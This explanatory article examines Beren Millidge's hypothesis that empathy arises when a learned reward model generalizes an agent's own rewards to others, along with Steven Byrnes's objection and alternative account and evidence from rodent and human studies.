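# Beren Millidge's hypothesis that empathy follows from learned reward models

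## The argument: how a selfish learner could come to value what happens to others

Empathy is the capacity to share another's feelings, or to respond to them as if they were one's own. Biologists usually say it evolved because animals that care about one another can cooperate, and cooperators leave more offspring. Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, hypothesizes instead that an animal or machine whose built-in rewards are wholly selfish will still come to place some value on what happens to others. It has to learn from limited experience which situations are rewarding, and what it learns about its own situations carries over to similar ones in which someone else is eating or in pain.

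Millidge set this out in a post, *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, while head of research at Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want). Conjecture's copy (2023) is dated 4 February. Millidge labels the post "Pretty speculative but built on scientific literature", which is fair, since it contains an argument and an interpretation of other people's findings but no new experiment or simulation.

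Millidge complains that much of the research on empathy doesn't address why we have it. In Millidge's view, researchers tacitly assume that anything so complex must be a special module that evolved separately because it was advantageous. The usual explanation of the advantage is reciprocal altruism. Animals that help others tend to get help back, and nobody wants an obvious freeloader in a coalition. Jay Schulkin of Georgetown University puts this view simply in *Psychobiological basis of empathy* (2003): "Empathy evolved to facilitate social behavior."

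Millidge thinks that the basic empathic response arises by default, and that evolution has strengthened it in some places, such as parental care, and weakened it in others, such as dealings with rivals. One reader, in the comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, suggested the weaker claim that only "the potential for empathy" follows from learned reward models, and Millidge's replies to critics come close to accepting that. His emphasis has since shifted. In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he traces kindness and love to selection for cooperation, though both accounts could be true.

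### The parts of the learner

The argument starts from *primary reward*, the built-in signal of how good or bad an experience, such as eating or being in pain, was for the agent itself. This signal is selfish by design. Another animal's meal does not trigger it, because that meal does not raise the agent's own blood sugar.

The agent also has a *world model*, a learned model of its surroundings. The agent trains it to predict what the senses will deliver next, correcting it when a prediction is wrong. Reward plays no part in this training. To predict well, the world model compresses each situation into an internal code, which one can picture as a long list of numbers. The space of all such codes is the *latent space*, where similar situations lie close together. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge maps the scheme onto the mammalian brain, with the cortex as the world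 model and the basal ganglia, structures beneath it, as the part that learns from reward. He warns that this picture is "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects".

Primary reward is far smaller than the latent space. It amounts to one number, or a modest set of them. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who prefers the term "innate drives", guesses in *Social drives 1* that humans have dozens. A latent code of only a hundred yes-or-no features would distinguish about 10³⁰ situations, and a human lifetime lasts under four billion seconds, so no agent can try every situation to find out how it feels.

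So the agent needs a *learned reward model*, a function that takes the code of a situation and predicts the primary reward, even for situations the agent has never experienced. Millidge treats its training as ordinary supervised learning. The model learns from pairs of codes and rewards in the agent's history, adjusting to reduce the *prediction error*, the gap between the predicted reward and the reward received. The agent needs this model to plan because imagined actions produce no actual reward, so it can judge them only by the reward the model predicts.

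A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. Millidge's *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) uses the example of AlphaGo, a Go program in which a neural network estimates, long before the game is won, how good a board position is. A standard way to train a value function V is to nudge V(s), the estimate for the present situation s, towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future reward.

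A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that his argument concerns value functions more than reward models in the narrow sense. A predictor of immediate reward is one more piece of knowledge about the world, and it need not affect what the agent does any more than the ability to tell odd numbers from even ones. The commenter argued that the value function instead produces gut reactions to a thought and sways decisions. Millidge agreed that the reward model need not be the source of feelings. The correction does not undermine his argument, since the agent learns both functions from the same codes and either can overgeneralize. But to change behaviour, the overgeneralizing has to happen in whatever function the agent uses to choose.

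### From one's own reward to another's

A compact world model would describe eating as a sequence in which food goes into a mouth, chewing follows, and hunger subsides. Nearly all of this is the same whoever is eating, so efficient codes for "I eat" and "you eat" will share most of their content. Millidge compares this to how a vision system recognizes an object wherever it appears in an image. He calls such actions *natural abstractions*, categories that a good learner will discover because they reflect how the world is structured.

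The reward model is trained only on the agent's own experiences, such as eating and feeling good. If the model is smooth, a small change in the code produces only a small change in the predicted reward. Then, when the agent watches somebody else eat, the world model produces a code much like that of the agent's own meals, and the reward model predicts a similar reward. This is *spillover*, the value that a learned reward model or value function assigns to another agent's state because that state resembles the agent's own. Spillover also occurs with bad experiences, so another's pain takes on some of the negative value of the agent's own. Millidge calls the result "proto-empathy". He also describes the reward model as having "mis-generalized", and its prediction is indeed wrong as a forecast of the agent's own reward.

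An agent that picks plans by their predicted value will then tend to favor plans in which the other gets fed and avoid plans in which the other gets hurt. Millidge identifies this with *prosocial motivation*, the desire to benefit another even when doing so leaves one worse off. He distinguishes it from *neural resonance*, an automatic bodily or emotional reaction to another's state, such as wincing at their pain. He proposes that resonance comes from a parallel error in a different system, one that learns to predict bodily reactions rather than reward.

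Overlap between self and other can also lead to conflict. Another commenter suggested that an agent which reuses its own machinery to model other people's values may end up adopting their tastes. Seeing that you like chocolate, it would conclude that chocolate is good for it to eat, and if there were only one bar, it would compete with you for it. The commenter had a somewhat different mechanism in mind, but here too, similarity alone does not determine what the agent will generalize from itself to others or from others to itself.

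### A toy example

This illustrative example is not from Millidge. Suppose the world model represents each situation with three features, each either 1 or 0: whether someone is eating, whether the situation concerns the agent, and whether it concerns someone else. The reward model is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. It is trained on only two situations, "I eat" with a reward of 10 and "I do not eat" with a reward of 0.

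| Situation | Code (eating, self, other) | Reward in training | Prediction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I eat | (1, 1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| I do not eat | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| You eat | (1, 0, 1) | none | 10 |
| You do not eat | (0, 0, 1) | none | 0 |

"I do not eat" forces the weight on "self" to be 0, so "I eat" forces the weight on "eating" to be 10. The weight on "other" could be anything, because that feature was never 1 during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the smallest weights that fit the data if it starts from zero, and these are (10, 0, 0). The prediction for "you eat" is therefore 10, the same as for the agent's own meal.

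The argument doesn't require the agent to be confused about who is eating. The code clearly marks the difference, but the reward model ignores the marker because it has never affected reward in the agent's experience so far.

The example also shows that the phrase "close together in latent space" can mislead. The prediction carries over from "I eat" to "you eat" but not to "I do not eat", even though the code for "I eat" is farther from "you eat" (distance √2, about 1.4) than from "I do not eat" (distance 1). Whether a prediction carries over depends on whether the two situations share the features the reward model has learned to rely on, and overall resemblance is only a rough guide to that.

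### Why not keep self and other apart?

Spillover would vanish if the world model used one set of codes for everything that happens to the agent and an unrelated set for everything that happens to others. In the toy example, this means replacing "eating" with two features, "I am eating" and "you are eating". Training then puts a weight of 10 on the first and 0 on the second, so the agent places no value on your meal.

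Millidge thinks learners will not naturally build such a model, because it is wasteful. Every concept would need one version for oneself and another for others, which he estimates would take at least twice the storage and data. An agent with n concepts could use n shared features and two markers for who is involved, whereas the self-centred design needs 2n features. The need for extra data may be the bigger problem, because a self-centred agent that burned its own hand would learn nothing about what happens when somebody else touches the stove.

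This is a good argument against complete separation, but it doesn't rule out partial separation. A world model can have both shared and private features, and private ones would be useful because eating feels different from watching someone else eat. Suppose the toy world model keeps its shared "eating" feature and adds two private ones, "I am eating" and "you are eating", each of which takes the value k when it applies. The smallest-weight solution now divides the credit for the agent's own meal between the shared feature and "I am eating", and the prediction for "you eat" becomes 10/(1 + k²). This prediction is 10 at k = 0, where the spillover is complete, and falls to 5 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 3. Millidge's point about efficiency therefore makes some overlap likely but doesn't determine how much, and an overlap close to zero would be of little practical interest.

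### An agent that understands others and does not care

Millidge sharpens the argument with a contrast case. AIXI is a mathematical idealization of a perfectly rational agent, too demanding for any real computer to run. As he describes it, AIXI has a fixed utility function (a scoring rule for states of the world) that it can query directly for any outcome it imagines. (In Marcus Hutter's original definition AIXI receives its reward as part of its input. Millidge uses the name more loosely, for a planner with the utility function built in.)

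Such an agent would excel at *mentalizing*, which is modelling what another agent thinks or feels and need not involve caring about it. Millidge expects any sufficiently capable world model to mentalize, because other minds are part of the environment and modelling them greatly improves predictions. AIXI would know that its actions were causing someone distress. But it never has to guess what is valuable, so it never guesses too broadly, and the distress would not matter to it unless its utility function included it. Millidge likens it to the popular image of the psychopath.

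He thinks real agents cannot be like this, which was the thesis of *AGI will have learnt reward models*, the post his empathy post builds on. He asks the reader to try writing the utility function of an agent that should fill the universe with paperclips. If the function scores what the agent currently observes, paperclips count only while the agent is looking at them, so it does best by never looking away. If the function scores the agent's internal description of the world instead, the designers must understand that description in advance, and the function breaks when the agent learns enough to reorganize the description. Millidge admits that he cannot prove the task impossible, but he concludes that for complex goals in a complex world, agents will have to learn their utility functions from examples, and that learned functions come with characteristic errors. Spillover looks like one of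 these errors. Another is that an agent on a long run of success may start to predict high reward everywhere, even in bad situations. An agent that keeps failing may predict low reward everywhere and stop trying things that would work.

The comparison with AIXI separates understanding others from caring about them, which ordinary talk of empathy treats as one thing. An agent comes to understand others by learning to predict them, but on Millidge's account it comes to care about them because it had to guess at its own reward. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the account: as a learned reward model gets better at predicting the agent's own reward, it becomes more like AIXI's built-in function and less likely to mistakenly assign reward to what happens to others.

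### Forerunners

The idea that people feel for others by reusing their own representations predates Millidge's post, and he credits two forerunners in a footnote. One is simulation theory, which holds that we understand others by running our own mental processes as if we were in their place. The other is the perception-action model of the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal. According to *Empathy* (Preston and de Waal, 2000), perceiving another's state maps it directly onto the observer's own representations, which then activate responses in the observer. They offered this as the proximate explanation of how empathy works, alongside an ultimate explanation of why it evolved, which listed benefits such as group alarm and the responsiveness of mothers to infants.

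Millidge describes his contribution as the claim that any system that learns a reward model on top of a world model should show this mapping, so it did not have to evolve as a special ability. Part of this claim was already in the literature. In *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, Buchanan and Preston (2014) call the shared representations "a byproduct" of a nervous system that makes efficient use of what it has already encoded, which is nearly the same as Millidge's argument from inefficiency.

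The larger difference is in how they explain the motive to help. Buchanan and Preston attribute it to the circuits that make mammals respond to distressed young. Those circuits evolved because they benefited the animals' offspring, but strangers in need can also activate them. Millidge attributes the motive to an overgeneralized reward model instead. If he is right, a learner could acquire a motive to help without descending from animals that cared for their young.

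### What the hypothesis predicts

Millidge predicts from this argument that empathy should rise with the similarity between the agent and the other, because similar agents get similar codes. It should also vary continuously, because closeness in latent space is a matter of degree. In the toy formula, the value of your meal likewise shrinks smoothly as k grows.

He says his hypothesis fits the finding that people empathise more with their own groups and with species more closely related to us. But this gives little reason to prefer his account to its rivals. Preston and de Waal (2002) already report strong effects of familiarity and past experience in humans and other animals in the journal version of *Empathy*. The review *Why help others* explains such effects within the perception-action model by *self-other overlap*, the degree to which a system uses the same internal representations for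 itself and for others. An evolutionary account predicts much the same pattern, because the individuals most like us have usually been our kin and allies.

The hypothesis also predicts that empathy depends on how well the reward model generalizes and how well the latent space captures the natural abstractions of the environment, so larger models may show broader empathy. Millidge adds that larger models may also make finer distinctions, which would narrow their empathy. In the toy example, greater capacity could raise or lower k, so almost any result would be consistent with the prediction as it stands.

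Mirror neurons are cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Millidge expects similar units to appear in artificial networks trained among other agents, even if nobody designs them in, because a compact world model needs units that respond to an action regardless of who performs it. Finding them would support the claim that a learner uses shared codes for itself and others. It would not show that the learner also extends the value it places on its own experiences to those of others, which is the step that matters for caring.

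A more telling test would be whether an artificial agent with selfish rewards and no evolved social drives gives anything up for another's sake. The agent would also need long experience of watching others eat while its own hunger stays the same. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that this experience would teach it to distinguish another's eating from its own.

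## The main objection: further learning should remove the effect

Steven Byrnes raised the main objection in the comments under *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. Suppose that the only primary reward is for eating chocolate. Early in training, the agent sees someone else eating chocolate and its reward model predicts a reward, as Millidge says. But the agent gets no chocolate, so no reward follows. The learning algorithm treats the gap as a prediction error and lowers the prediction. Eventually the model should predict reward only when the agent itself eats chocolate. Since adults do feel for others, Byrnes concludes that something else must sustain their empathy.

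He gave a numerical example of this in an online exchange with Marc Carauleanu, who has made claims similar to Millidge's. Let V(I eat a cookie) be 10 and V(Joe eats a cookie) be 2, where the 2 comes entirely from the overlap between the two situations. The reward when Joe eats a cookie is 0, so each cookie he eats moves V(Joe eats a cookie) towards 0. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.5, each correction removes half the remaining error, and the value falls from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. After ten cookies it is about 0.002. With a learning rate of 0.01, the value would take 69 cookies to halve, but it would still approach zero.

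Carauleanu suggested, but was unsure, that a brain might not correct an error when so little is at stake. Carauleanu also shared Byrnes's view that brains probably have special mechanisms to protect the overlap.

### Tofu and feta

Byrnes expanded the objection in *Against empathy-by-default*, published in October 2024, using the example of tofu and feta. Both are foods, they look alike, and people pick up both with a fork. If similarity were enough to transfer value from one thing to another, people who like tofu would like feta for that reason. But adults who have tried both have a separate opinion of each.

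Byrnes thinks "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" are just as easy to tell apart. Only in the first case should I chew and expect to taste something and feel full. A world model that gave both situations the same code would predict badly, so training for accuracy forces some difference between the codes. The reward model can then use that difference to learn from repeated experience that reward comes when I eat and not when Ahmed does.

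This is a good answer to Millidge's point about efficiency, since recording who is eating takes only a little extra information, and the agent needs that information anyway.

The argument works best for everyday events. Most people have watched others eat thousands of times, and each time they could learn that someone else's food doesn't fill them up. Few people have seen a stranger break a leg more than a few times, so the reward model would have less evidence to correct it there. But the correction could generalize. An agent that has learned from meals and stubbed toes that other people's experiences bring it no reward might apply the same lesson to broken legs.

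Byrnes concedes that spillover should occur briefly. A child who loves tofu may like the look of the first piece of feta they see, until they taste it or somebody tells them what it is. A baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing someone else get one for a while. But Byrnes doubts that this matters, and says the effect on motivation "doesn't even last five minutes".

Byrnes also concedes that the overlap in concepts lasts. Some of the same neurons probably fire when I think about my own happiness and when I think about Ahmed's, and the objection gives no reason for further learning to change that. Byrnes calls the result "empathetic simulation", which can accompany any motive or none, and which even a torturer could use. So he disputes only that prosocial motivation arises from the architecture alone, and he thinks evolution may have used the lasting overlap to build real social instincts.

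### The toy example, continued

The toy reward model from the previous section predicted 10 for "you eat" because its training data included no cases about other people. Suppose the data now includes two such cases, "you eat" and "you do not eat", each with a reward of 0. The outcome depends on what the model can represent.

The original model is purely additive, and no choice of its three weights fits all four cases. The weights that minimize the sum of squared errors are 5 for "eating", 2.5 for "self" and −2.5 for "other". A second model adds the feature "I am the one eating" and can fit every case exactly with a weight of 10 on that feature and 0 on the rest.

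| Situation | Actual reward | Additive model | Model with "I am the one eating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I eat | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| I do not eat | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| You eat | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| You do not eat | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

In the additive model, an agent deciding whether to feed you compares the predictions for "you eat" and "you do not eat". The difference is still 5, the same as for the agent's own meals, even though the prediction for "you eat" has dropped from 10 to 2.5. Because the model has a single weight on eating, it must assign the same value to everybody's meals, and more experience of the same kind won't change that. In the second model, the spillover vanishes completely.

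Real learners are much more like the second model, since any brain can represent who is eating. How quickly learning removes the spillover still depends on how strongly the codes distinguish self from other. The previous section gave the toy model private features for "I am eating" and "you are eating", with strength k. For any k above 0, training on all four cases eventually removes the spillover. For small k, gradient descent removes the last of it at a rate roughly proportional to k², so this takes about 77 times as long at k = 0.1 as at k = 1. An agent whose codes barely distinguish self from other therefore starts with the most spillover and keeps it longest.

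Whether spillover persists depends on the model's capacity, how much corrective experience it gets, and whether it keeps learning. A model that stopped learning before it had seen anyone else eat would keep predicting 10 for your meals. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes allows that brains do sometimes learn something permanently, as when a young bird imprints on its parent, but he thinks reward keeps updating human desires into adulthood. Someone who tries a thing they expected to like, and finds it miserable and embarrassing with no upside, might try it once more but probably not ten times.

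### Desensitization and the surviving flinch

One commenter doubted that the response to chocolate survives, since watching somebody eat it doesn't automatically bring the taste to mind. Byrnes offered a better example. He still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch to the stomach. He might stop if he saw it every day, but he suspects this would mostly be because cringing is unpleasant and he would learn to direct his attention elsewhere.

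Millidge thought it more likely that the response itself fades. He replied that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitized to strongly positive sights as well as strongly negative ones. Learned avoidance can't easily explain the positive cases, because people should seek out a pleasant feeling. The point is reasonable, though he cites no data for it. But Byrnes's objection also predicts fading with exposure, so the fading doesn't explain why any empathy remains.

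Millidge explains the remaining effect by proposing that other mechanisms, learned or innate, reward the signal. The brain might pass the prediction error to another region, which detects whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and sends back a positive or negative reward. If Joe is a friend, his cookie then brings the agent a real reward of, say, 2, and there is no error left to correct. This could work, but it changes the hypothesis. If the mechanism is innate, the agent's rewards are no longer purely selfish, and if it is learned, something must have rewarded that learning. Byrnes asked how the region would tell friends from enemies and got no answer in that exchange.

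Another commenter on the same post argued that a flinch at somebody else's injury might survive evolution because it does the observer little harm. Changing one's plans to spare others can do the observer more harm, so the commenter expected learning to soon remove that habit. Millidge largely agreed, and he told another critic that the effect would "probably wash out" under strong optimization against it. He still maintained that evolution, or a designer, can build on the initial spillover.

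Byrnes later gave reasons why learning might remove a motive but leave a flinch. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow to the stomach, it is worth tensing up every time, because about fifty needless flinches are less harmful than one serious injury. A sensible learning rule would therefore correct false alarms only weakly. He also guesses that the brain uses something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe. The larger system can handle thoughts such as "I'll do X in order to avoid Y", which is a better thought the worse Y is, so it should easily distinguish Ahmed's pain from one's own.

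This fits Millidge's division between neural resonance and prosocial motivation, which he assigns to separate learning systems. The objection is much stronger against the motive to help than against resonance, because a mistake in resonance does the agent little harm, while a mistake in helping leaves the agent worse off and comes from a system that is good at telling cases apart. We therefore learn little about whether spillover can explain helping from evidence that people or animals wince at each other's pain.

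### When other people's welfare predicts one's own

The cookie example assumes that nothing good follows for the agent when Joe eats. One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* pointed out that this may be false in a very social species. Young animals that can't look after themselves do better when those around them are doing well, and a gift or even a smile may make it more likely that somebody feeds them. If a well-fed Joe tends to share his food later, and that prospect is worth 3 to the agent, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the value of Joe's cookie settles at 2.7.

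This value survives because it accurately predicts the agent's own reward. For the same reason, it isn't spillover, and it should disappear when Joe has nothing left to share. Byrnes compares it to flattery, which lasts only as long as it is useful. The commenter replied that being nice is rewarded in almost every environment, so people correctly keep predicting a reward. But that doesn't explain why people help when they can see that they will gain nothing.

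Byrnes doesn't think a habit of kindness learned in childhood would simply carry over. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started driving without a second thought once he was old enough. Similarly, people don't keep wearing winter coats when they travel to the tropics.

Matthew Barnett gave a more careful version. In a society with working laws, most people learn that hurting others is against their own interests, and they come to hold this as a moral principle, so they don't abandon it the moment circumstances change. Byrnes answered that useful habits don't generally become moral principles. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, but nobody feels guilty about not using one when it would damage a fragile book. He attributes the difference between moral principles and useful habits to an innate drive to follow the norms of people one admires. Barnett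 reasonably replied that people may moralize the habits that make others trust them, since somebody who thinks theft is wrong is safer to deal with than somebody who only thinks it is against their interests. This may explain a good deal of moral behaviour, but it requires either teaching or evolution, and neither follows from a learned reward model alone.

### When simulating others carries feelings along

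Jan Kulveit had expected an argument from simulation instead. Simulating other people's thinking with our own brains is an efficient way to predict them, and it sets off some of the same bodily feelings. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* describes a version of this in computing terms. The circuit that predicts whether another person will be happy writes its prediction to the same memory address that holds predictions about one's own emotions. The brain then acts on whatever is stored there unless a flag marks it as somebody else's.

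An agent can't unlearn these feelings as easily, because it needs the simulation to predict people. But it could learn to set the flag. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* attributes the survival of the shared address partly to its usefulness for cooperation, so the explanation again relies on evolution.

Byrnes accepts that people simulate each other by default but denies that this motivates them to help. He gives the example of someone who likes picking up feta with a fork and now picks up tofu. Their enjoyment rightly carries over if they like the feeling of the fork sliding in, but not if they only want feta for its taste, because brains keep track of why something is good as well as whether it is. Likewise, a person with no social instincts might be reminded of their own pain when someone else gets punched, notice that this punch doesn't hurt, and carry on with their day. Byrnes thinks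 such an unpleasant thought is far too weak to explain why people submit to torture for the sake of others.

Another commenter described turning a losing game around at the last moment, picturing the opponent's dismay and feeling glee. Accurately simulating someone's feelings evidently doesn't determine how the simulator will feel about them, so something else must.

### Byrnes's alternative

Byrnes proposes that that something is a set of innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He described them in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a November 2024 post, and developed the account a year later in *Social drives 1*. The third version of the accompanying preprint, also titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, appeared in May 2026. The mechanism it proposes combines innate visual detectors, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem control over attention and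 learning rates.

The process begins with detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. When one fires, it raises an innate flag that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". Learned predictors extend the flag to absent people, so thinking of a friend can raise it too.

The flag then reduces attention to the agent's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Suppose I have just noticed my boss, Zoe, who looks stressed. My concepts for feelings are briefly disconnected from how I feel, so they settle on the feeling that fits Zoe, which is stress.

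A learned predictor translates those concepts into signals the innate circuits can use, such as arousal, pleasure or displeasure. It learned to do this only when I was attending to my own body. While the flag is up, its learning rate is zero, so it responds to Zoe's state without being corrected when my own body fails to match, which answers the prediction-error objection.

Another innate setting tracks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The circuit turns a friend's pleasure into positive reward and their displeasure into negative reward, which produces compassion. It reverses the signs for an enemy, which produces spite. The reaction is stronger when the encounter feels important. Byrnes uses diagrams rather than a formula, but the reward is roughly the friend-or-enemy setting, times importance, times the other person's apparent pleasure.

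Because this is a real primary reward, ordinary learning now maintains the motive to help. *Social drives 1* illustrates this with the fear of spiders. An innate detector can make the sight of a spider unpleasant, but it can't detect a spider that you merely know is behind you. If only the value function generalized from seen spiders to unseen ones, you could close your eyes, receive no further punishment, and soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. The fear lasts if the generalizing happens in a predictor that feeds into the reward signal, because the unseen spider then produces actual punishment. Millidge's spillover happens in the value function or reward model, where later rewards correct it, whereas Byrnes puts the generalization from self to other before the reward signal.

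In the 2025 version, Byrnes divides the circuit's output according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. "Sympathy Reward" makes you want your friends to be happy, and "Approval Reward" makes you want them to think well of you. With enemies, the circuit instead rewards you when they suffer and when you provoke them. Sympathy Reward also gives you a reason to ignore a friend's pain, since ignoring it avoids the punishment as effectively as relieving it. Byrnes had suggested this learned avoidance to Millidge in 2023.

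Byrnes's account is more detailed than Millidge's but no better established. He calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the flag is in the brain, though he suggests looking for it by tracing the connections from the brainstem's face detectors. He also told a reader of *Social drives 1* that he doubts psychology experiments could test such ideas well, because either result would be too easy to explain.

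### Where Byrnes and Millidge still differ

Millidge and Byrnes agree on more than the title *Against empathy-by-default* suggests. Both think that world models share concepts between self and other, that some value spills over at first, and that strong further learning would remove this spillover if nothing intervened. They also think that evolved mechanisms shape adult human empathy. Byrnes's circuit depends on the kind of generalization Millidge describes, since a predictor trained only on my own feelings has to make sensible predictions about Zoe's.

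Millidge and Byrnes disagree about what makes empathy last. Millidge attributes basic empathy to the overgeneralized reward model. Byrnes considers the overgeneralization a short-lived, unimportant mistake. He thinks people care about each other because evolution produced a circuit that detects others' feelings, protects that reading from correction and attaches reward to it.

Millidge and Byrnes also explain indifference to enemies differently. Millidge argues that people must learn from scratch to suppress their empathy for outgroups, because evolution can't encode in advance who will belong to one. Byrnes proposes that the friend-or-enemy setting is innate and that people learn from experience who falls on which side. This addresses Millidge's point without requiring people to learn the suppression itself.

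Byrnes has the stronger argument about what happens to uncorrected spillover in the long run. Millidge has conceded most of it, and his remaining reply depends on an additional source of reward. It is still unclear how long spillover lasts in a learner without that source, and whether it affects any choices that require the learner to give something up in the meantime. Byrnes expects spillover to disappear almost at once, whereas Millidge says its fate will depend on the learner's rewards and training data.

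## Evidence from animals and people

Animal studies can test whether empathy depends on an animal's own experience, as it should if it is spillover from a learned reward model, and whether it fades when that experience contradicts it. They cannot show what a learner without social instincts would do, because evolution has shaped every mammal's social behaviour.

### Where Millidge puts empathy in the brain

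Neuroscientists usually attribute prosocial motivation, neural resonance and mentalizing to partly separate brain circuits. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge proposes a different origin for each of the three.

Millidge attributes prosocial motivation to a reward model in the basal ganglia and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies dopamine. Dopamine release tends to rise when events are better than expected and fall when they are worse, much like a prediction error.

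Millidge attributes neural resonance to a separate predictor, which he places mainly in the amygdala. In his account, neither the flinch nor the motive to help causes the other.

Mentalizing needs only the world model in the cortex. Millidge suspects that mentalizing regions are active in empathy experiments because anyone who wants to help has to work out what the other person needs.

### Sharing pain and avoiding harm

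Rodents that watch another in pain often freeze, and their own sensitivity to pain changes. The review *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 124 studies of this emotional contagion in rodents, spanning 80 years. In *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks* (2026), mice watched another mouse receive a tail shock. Their pupils widened, and 88 of their brain regions became active, including every region active in the shocked mouse.

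Activity in the same region is consistent with the shared coding that Millidge expects, but doesn't prove it. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes a growing challenge to the idea that people represent their own and others' pain in the same way. The overlap may reflect general arousal, or distinct activity within one region. Recordings from single cells are better evidence, and some neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex respond both to the rat's own pain and to another's. But these neurons may partly signal that something deserves attention. *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch, 2022) describes recordings from 139 cells in this region that, as a population, responded similarly to shocks and to food.

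Millidge also writes that rats will not pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, found a weaker effect. They gave each rat four shocks, then let it choose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. They then made the lever it preferred also shock a neighboring rat. Over the next three days, 9 of 24 rats shifted significantly away from that lever, cutting their use of it by 25% to 80%. Only 1 of 14 rats shifted when there were no shocks, and none of 8 did when the shocks came at times unrelated to the rat's choices.

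Switching also depended on how much food the rats had to give up. When the harmful lever delivered two pellets and the harmless one delivered one, 3 of 7 rats switched to the harmless lever, but none of 11 switched when the harmful lever delivered three.

The most informative comparison involved 14 rats that had received no shocks themselves. As a group they did not shift significantly, but their difference from the shocked rats was clear only in the first session. Millidge's account predicts this, because a reward model that has never encountered a shock has learned nothing about shocks to apply to another rat. A fixed instinct to avoid another rat's squeals would not depend on having been shocked. But Byrnes's circuit also learns to interpret others' feelings from the animal's own, so it predicts the same result.

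The rats that switched mostly did so in the first session and did not switch back, even though shocking the neighbour never hurt them. This does not necessarily refute Byrnes's claim that spillover disappears almost at once, because an animal that avoids a lever rarely gets the experience that would correct its mistake. The experimenters forced only two presses of the harmful lever per session, so a rat that otherwise avoided it would have had six corrections in three days. The rats may also have found the neighbour's distress unpleasant in itself, in which case avoiding the lever was not a mistake.

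### Dopamine when another rat is fed or shocked

Vázquez and colleagues describe an experiment from their laboratory that comes closer to testing the prediction-error objection. A rat watched another rat receive sugar pellets in blocks of about 15 trials. At first the watching rat made the high-pitched calls that rats make in pleasant situations, but after several pellets it made more of the lower-pitched calls that rats make in distress. Its dopamine signals changed in a similar way.

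This is roughly the fading that Byrnes predicts. But unlearning alone should have left the rats indifferent, and they came to dislike the other rat getting food. They had also presumably seen other rats eat many times before, so if the unlearning lasted, the pleasure should already have been gone when the experiment began. Perhaps they expected the pellets for themselves, since they received them in other blocks. Food for others does not always become unpleasant, however. The review *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* (2023) reports that mice prefer feeding another mouse to feeding nobody, even when they get nothing either way.

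Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, found in eight rats that dopamine rose when a neighbour got a shock, whereas on Millidge's account it should fall. They suggest that the rats were relieved, because in this task a shock to the neighbour meant no shock for the watcher. Relief could have hidden a small negative response, so the experiment doesn't rule out spillover, but it does show that a rat's own safety can easily outweigh it.

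In a second task, Lichtenberg and colleagues let rats spare the neighbour a shock by not pressing for a food pellet. The rats pressed less often when the neighbour would be shocked than when no one would be, and less often still when they would be shocked themselves. When they held back, their dopamine response to the warning sound was weaker if they were sparing the neighbour than if they were sparing themselves. Either a partial spillover or an innate concern for others that is weaker than self-interest would produce this pattern.

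### Strangers and enemies

Millidge predicts that we feel more empathy for others who resemble us. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, asked 3,500 people to choose between photographed organisms. Empathy fell steeply with the time since a species' ancestors split from ours, then levelled off at a minimum. Similar latent codes would explain this, but so would the factors Ragusa (2025) points to in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*: recognizable faces and voices, shared bonding hormones, and children's stories that are mostly about mammals.

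Rats seemed to show a sharper bias in *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats* (2021). They released trapped rats of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one, although a shared brain network was active in both cases. Spillover alone would not predict such a sharp difference, since the two strains have much the same body and behaviour.

However, the bias in the older test may have come more from reluctance to meet a stranger than from weaker empathy. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, repeated the test with a divider that kept the rats apart after the release. In this version, 5 of 8 rats regularly freed a cagemate and 4 of 8 freed a stranger of another strain, while none of 8 learned to open an empty trap. In a second group, 31 of 56 rats became helpers, again with no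 significant bias. Groups of eight are too small to exclude a moderate bias, though, and individual rats freed strangers less consistently from day to day.

The same experiment is hard to reconcile with unprotected spillover. The rats that freed cagemates did so faster and more often over 12 daily sessions, although they got neither food nor contact for it. If their motive had rested on a mistaken prediction of reward, it should have weakened. Freeing the cagemate evidently gave the helper something it valued, perhaps an end to the distress calls.

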